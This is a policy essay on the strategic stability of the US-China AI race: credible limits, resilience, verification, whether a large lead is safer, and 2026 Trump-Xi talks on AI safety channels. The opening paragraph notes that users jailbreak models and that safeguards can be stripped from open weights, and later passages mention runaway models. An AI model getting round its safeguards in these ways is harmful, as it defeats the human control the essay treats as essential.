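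Developers can't yet reliably limit what an AI will do. Users keep finding ways to make models do things they should refuse, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove many of its safeguards. A model that is good at research in general could also help to design weapons, so an effective limit might rule out much useful science. The guarantee would also have to hold for later generations of AI, because each model can help to build its successor. Patell and Guest warn that a method for making an AI's behaviour permanent could entrench bad principles as easily as good ones, and could prevent people from correcting mistakes.

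The leader could instead build the limits into its weapons. In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would have to detect whether an attack had begun, and both sides would have reason to deceive it. A simpler restriction would disable a missile if it entered the rival's airspace, since the missile would only need to track its own location. The leader could also connect its military data centres to a switch that cut their power if sensors detected that the leader had struck first, but a false alarm could then disarm it when it had not.

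All these devices have the same weakness, which is that the leader builds them and can build others without the restrictions. This matters less if replacing the restricted systems would take years, because the rival would have time to notice and prepare. In an intelligence explosion the replacement might be ready in weeks, so the guarantee would be weakest in the abrupt case, where the rival needs it most.

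### Making an attack less useful

A leader can avoid the problem of promises by making an attack less likely to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter the military uses that rivals find for AI. The strategy is inspired by the developments that made the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union more stable. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

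If resilience halved the chance that a strike would work, from 0.6 to 0.3, the strike in the earlier example would avoid an expected loss of only 0.09 while adding an expected loss of 0.1. The trailing power would hold back even if it believed nothing the leader said. Resilience therefore has a large advantage over every proposal that relies on trust.

But resilience does not remove the rival's fear of domination, and it takes time to build. If a trailing power sees the leader moving its data centres underground, and expects a strike's chance of success to fall from 60% this year to perhaps 30% in two years, it may attack sooner. The leader could reduce this danger by protecting its systems before it was close to a decisive advantage, when its rival still had little reason to strike.

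Cold War stability depended on both superpowers having nuclear forces that could survive an attack. If China could protect its submarines, launchers and command systems against American AI, it would have less to fear from an American lead. A leading power that wanted to prevent war might therefore leave those protections alone, although its military planners would probably object.

### Inspection and secrecy

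Limits on AI are worth little to the trailing power if it can't tell whether the leader is following them. Patell and Guest point out that the trailing power would have to confirm both that the AI systems it knows about are safe from its point of view and that the leader has no others. Confirming the second is harder, and might require foreign inspectors to keep track of large amounts of computing power throughout the United States.

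Inspection also conflicts with secrecy, because an inspector who learns how a model works may learn how to build one. This is a strong objection for a leader that wants to keep its lead, but a weaker one for a leader willing to bargain over power in the way Chadefaux describes, since a leak narrows the gap and so removes some of the reason to attack. How much a leader is willing to reveal is therefore some evidence of whether it wants to keep its lead.

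Researchers hope to avoid the choice with chips that enforce agreed limits. In principle, such chips could stop a country from building certain capabilities with them, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop.

Inspectors also have to detect a hidden project early enough for the rival to respond. Suppose they would need three months to notice it. If the project would take two years to become decisive, the rival would have 21 months to respond, but if it would take only two months, inspectors would discover it too late. Verification is therefore much better suited to gradual progress. Slower progress gives inspectors more time, which is one way pacing and verification support each other.

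In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to develop the ability to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. IFP recommends that the government use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Preparing early makes sense even if neither government wants an agreement now, because they could not invent an inspection system in the middle of a crisis.

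### Is a large lead safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that a large American lead would be safer than a close race because it would give the United States time to make its AI safe. Once America was clearly going to win, Washington could offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for accepting limits on the spread of superintelligence. He expected China to accept because it could no longer win. The blog Noahpinion similarly predicts that China would be more willing to cooperate on AI safety if the United States were comfortably ahead. Anthropic also wants democracies to keep their lead so that they can shape the rules for AI.

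Bauschard takes the opposite view. He thinks China could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its chance to act is running out. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it believed American companies were nearing AGI. Katzke and Futerman's argument, described earlier, supports a similar conclusion.

Both sides could be right, because a large lead that already exists is different from one that is still growing. In Powell's model, a state that is already far behind has little reason to fight, and the dangerous time is while the leader is pulling away. Aschenbrenner's view is most likely to be right if the leader pulls away too quickly or too secretly for the rival to react. Bauschard's fear is most justified if the rival can see a decisive lead coming and has months in which to strike.

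If progress is slow, a large lead may not be decisive. The Soviet Union for years had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and did not attack. A large but stable lead of this kind could allow the leader to be careful without threatening its rival's survival.

The weakest part of Aschenbrenner's plan is the timing of the offer, which would come when the trailing power had the strongest reason to attack and the leader's promise was least credible. An earlier offer would be more credible because the trailing power could still punish the leader for breaking it. But the leader may be less willing to make one before it is sure of winning. The present American lead of about seven months is probably small enough for an early offer to work. Trying to turn that lead into an overwhelming one would mean passing through the most dangerous stage.

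### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. After the Beijing meeting in May, the two governments proposed a channel for warning each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The presidents agreed to set up the channel when they met in Washington in September (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Before that meeting, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two governments to discuss pacing frontier AI development as well.

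Bessent described a broader dialogue on "superintelligence" on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The article also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

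Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, however, opposed global rules that might constrain AI. The two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

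These agreements deal with accidents and misunderstandings. A warning channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway model for an attack, and human involvement could keep a machine from starting a war by accident. Neither would reduce a power shift that both governments fully understood, because none of the agreements limits how far or how fast either country may advance.

Other American policies would widen the gap. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. If such controls work, they increase the shift in power that Beijing has reason to fear.

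The exchange of testing methods may be the most useful part of the talks, because inspectors could not enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities until both countries agreed on how to measure them. The presidents are next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
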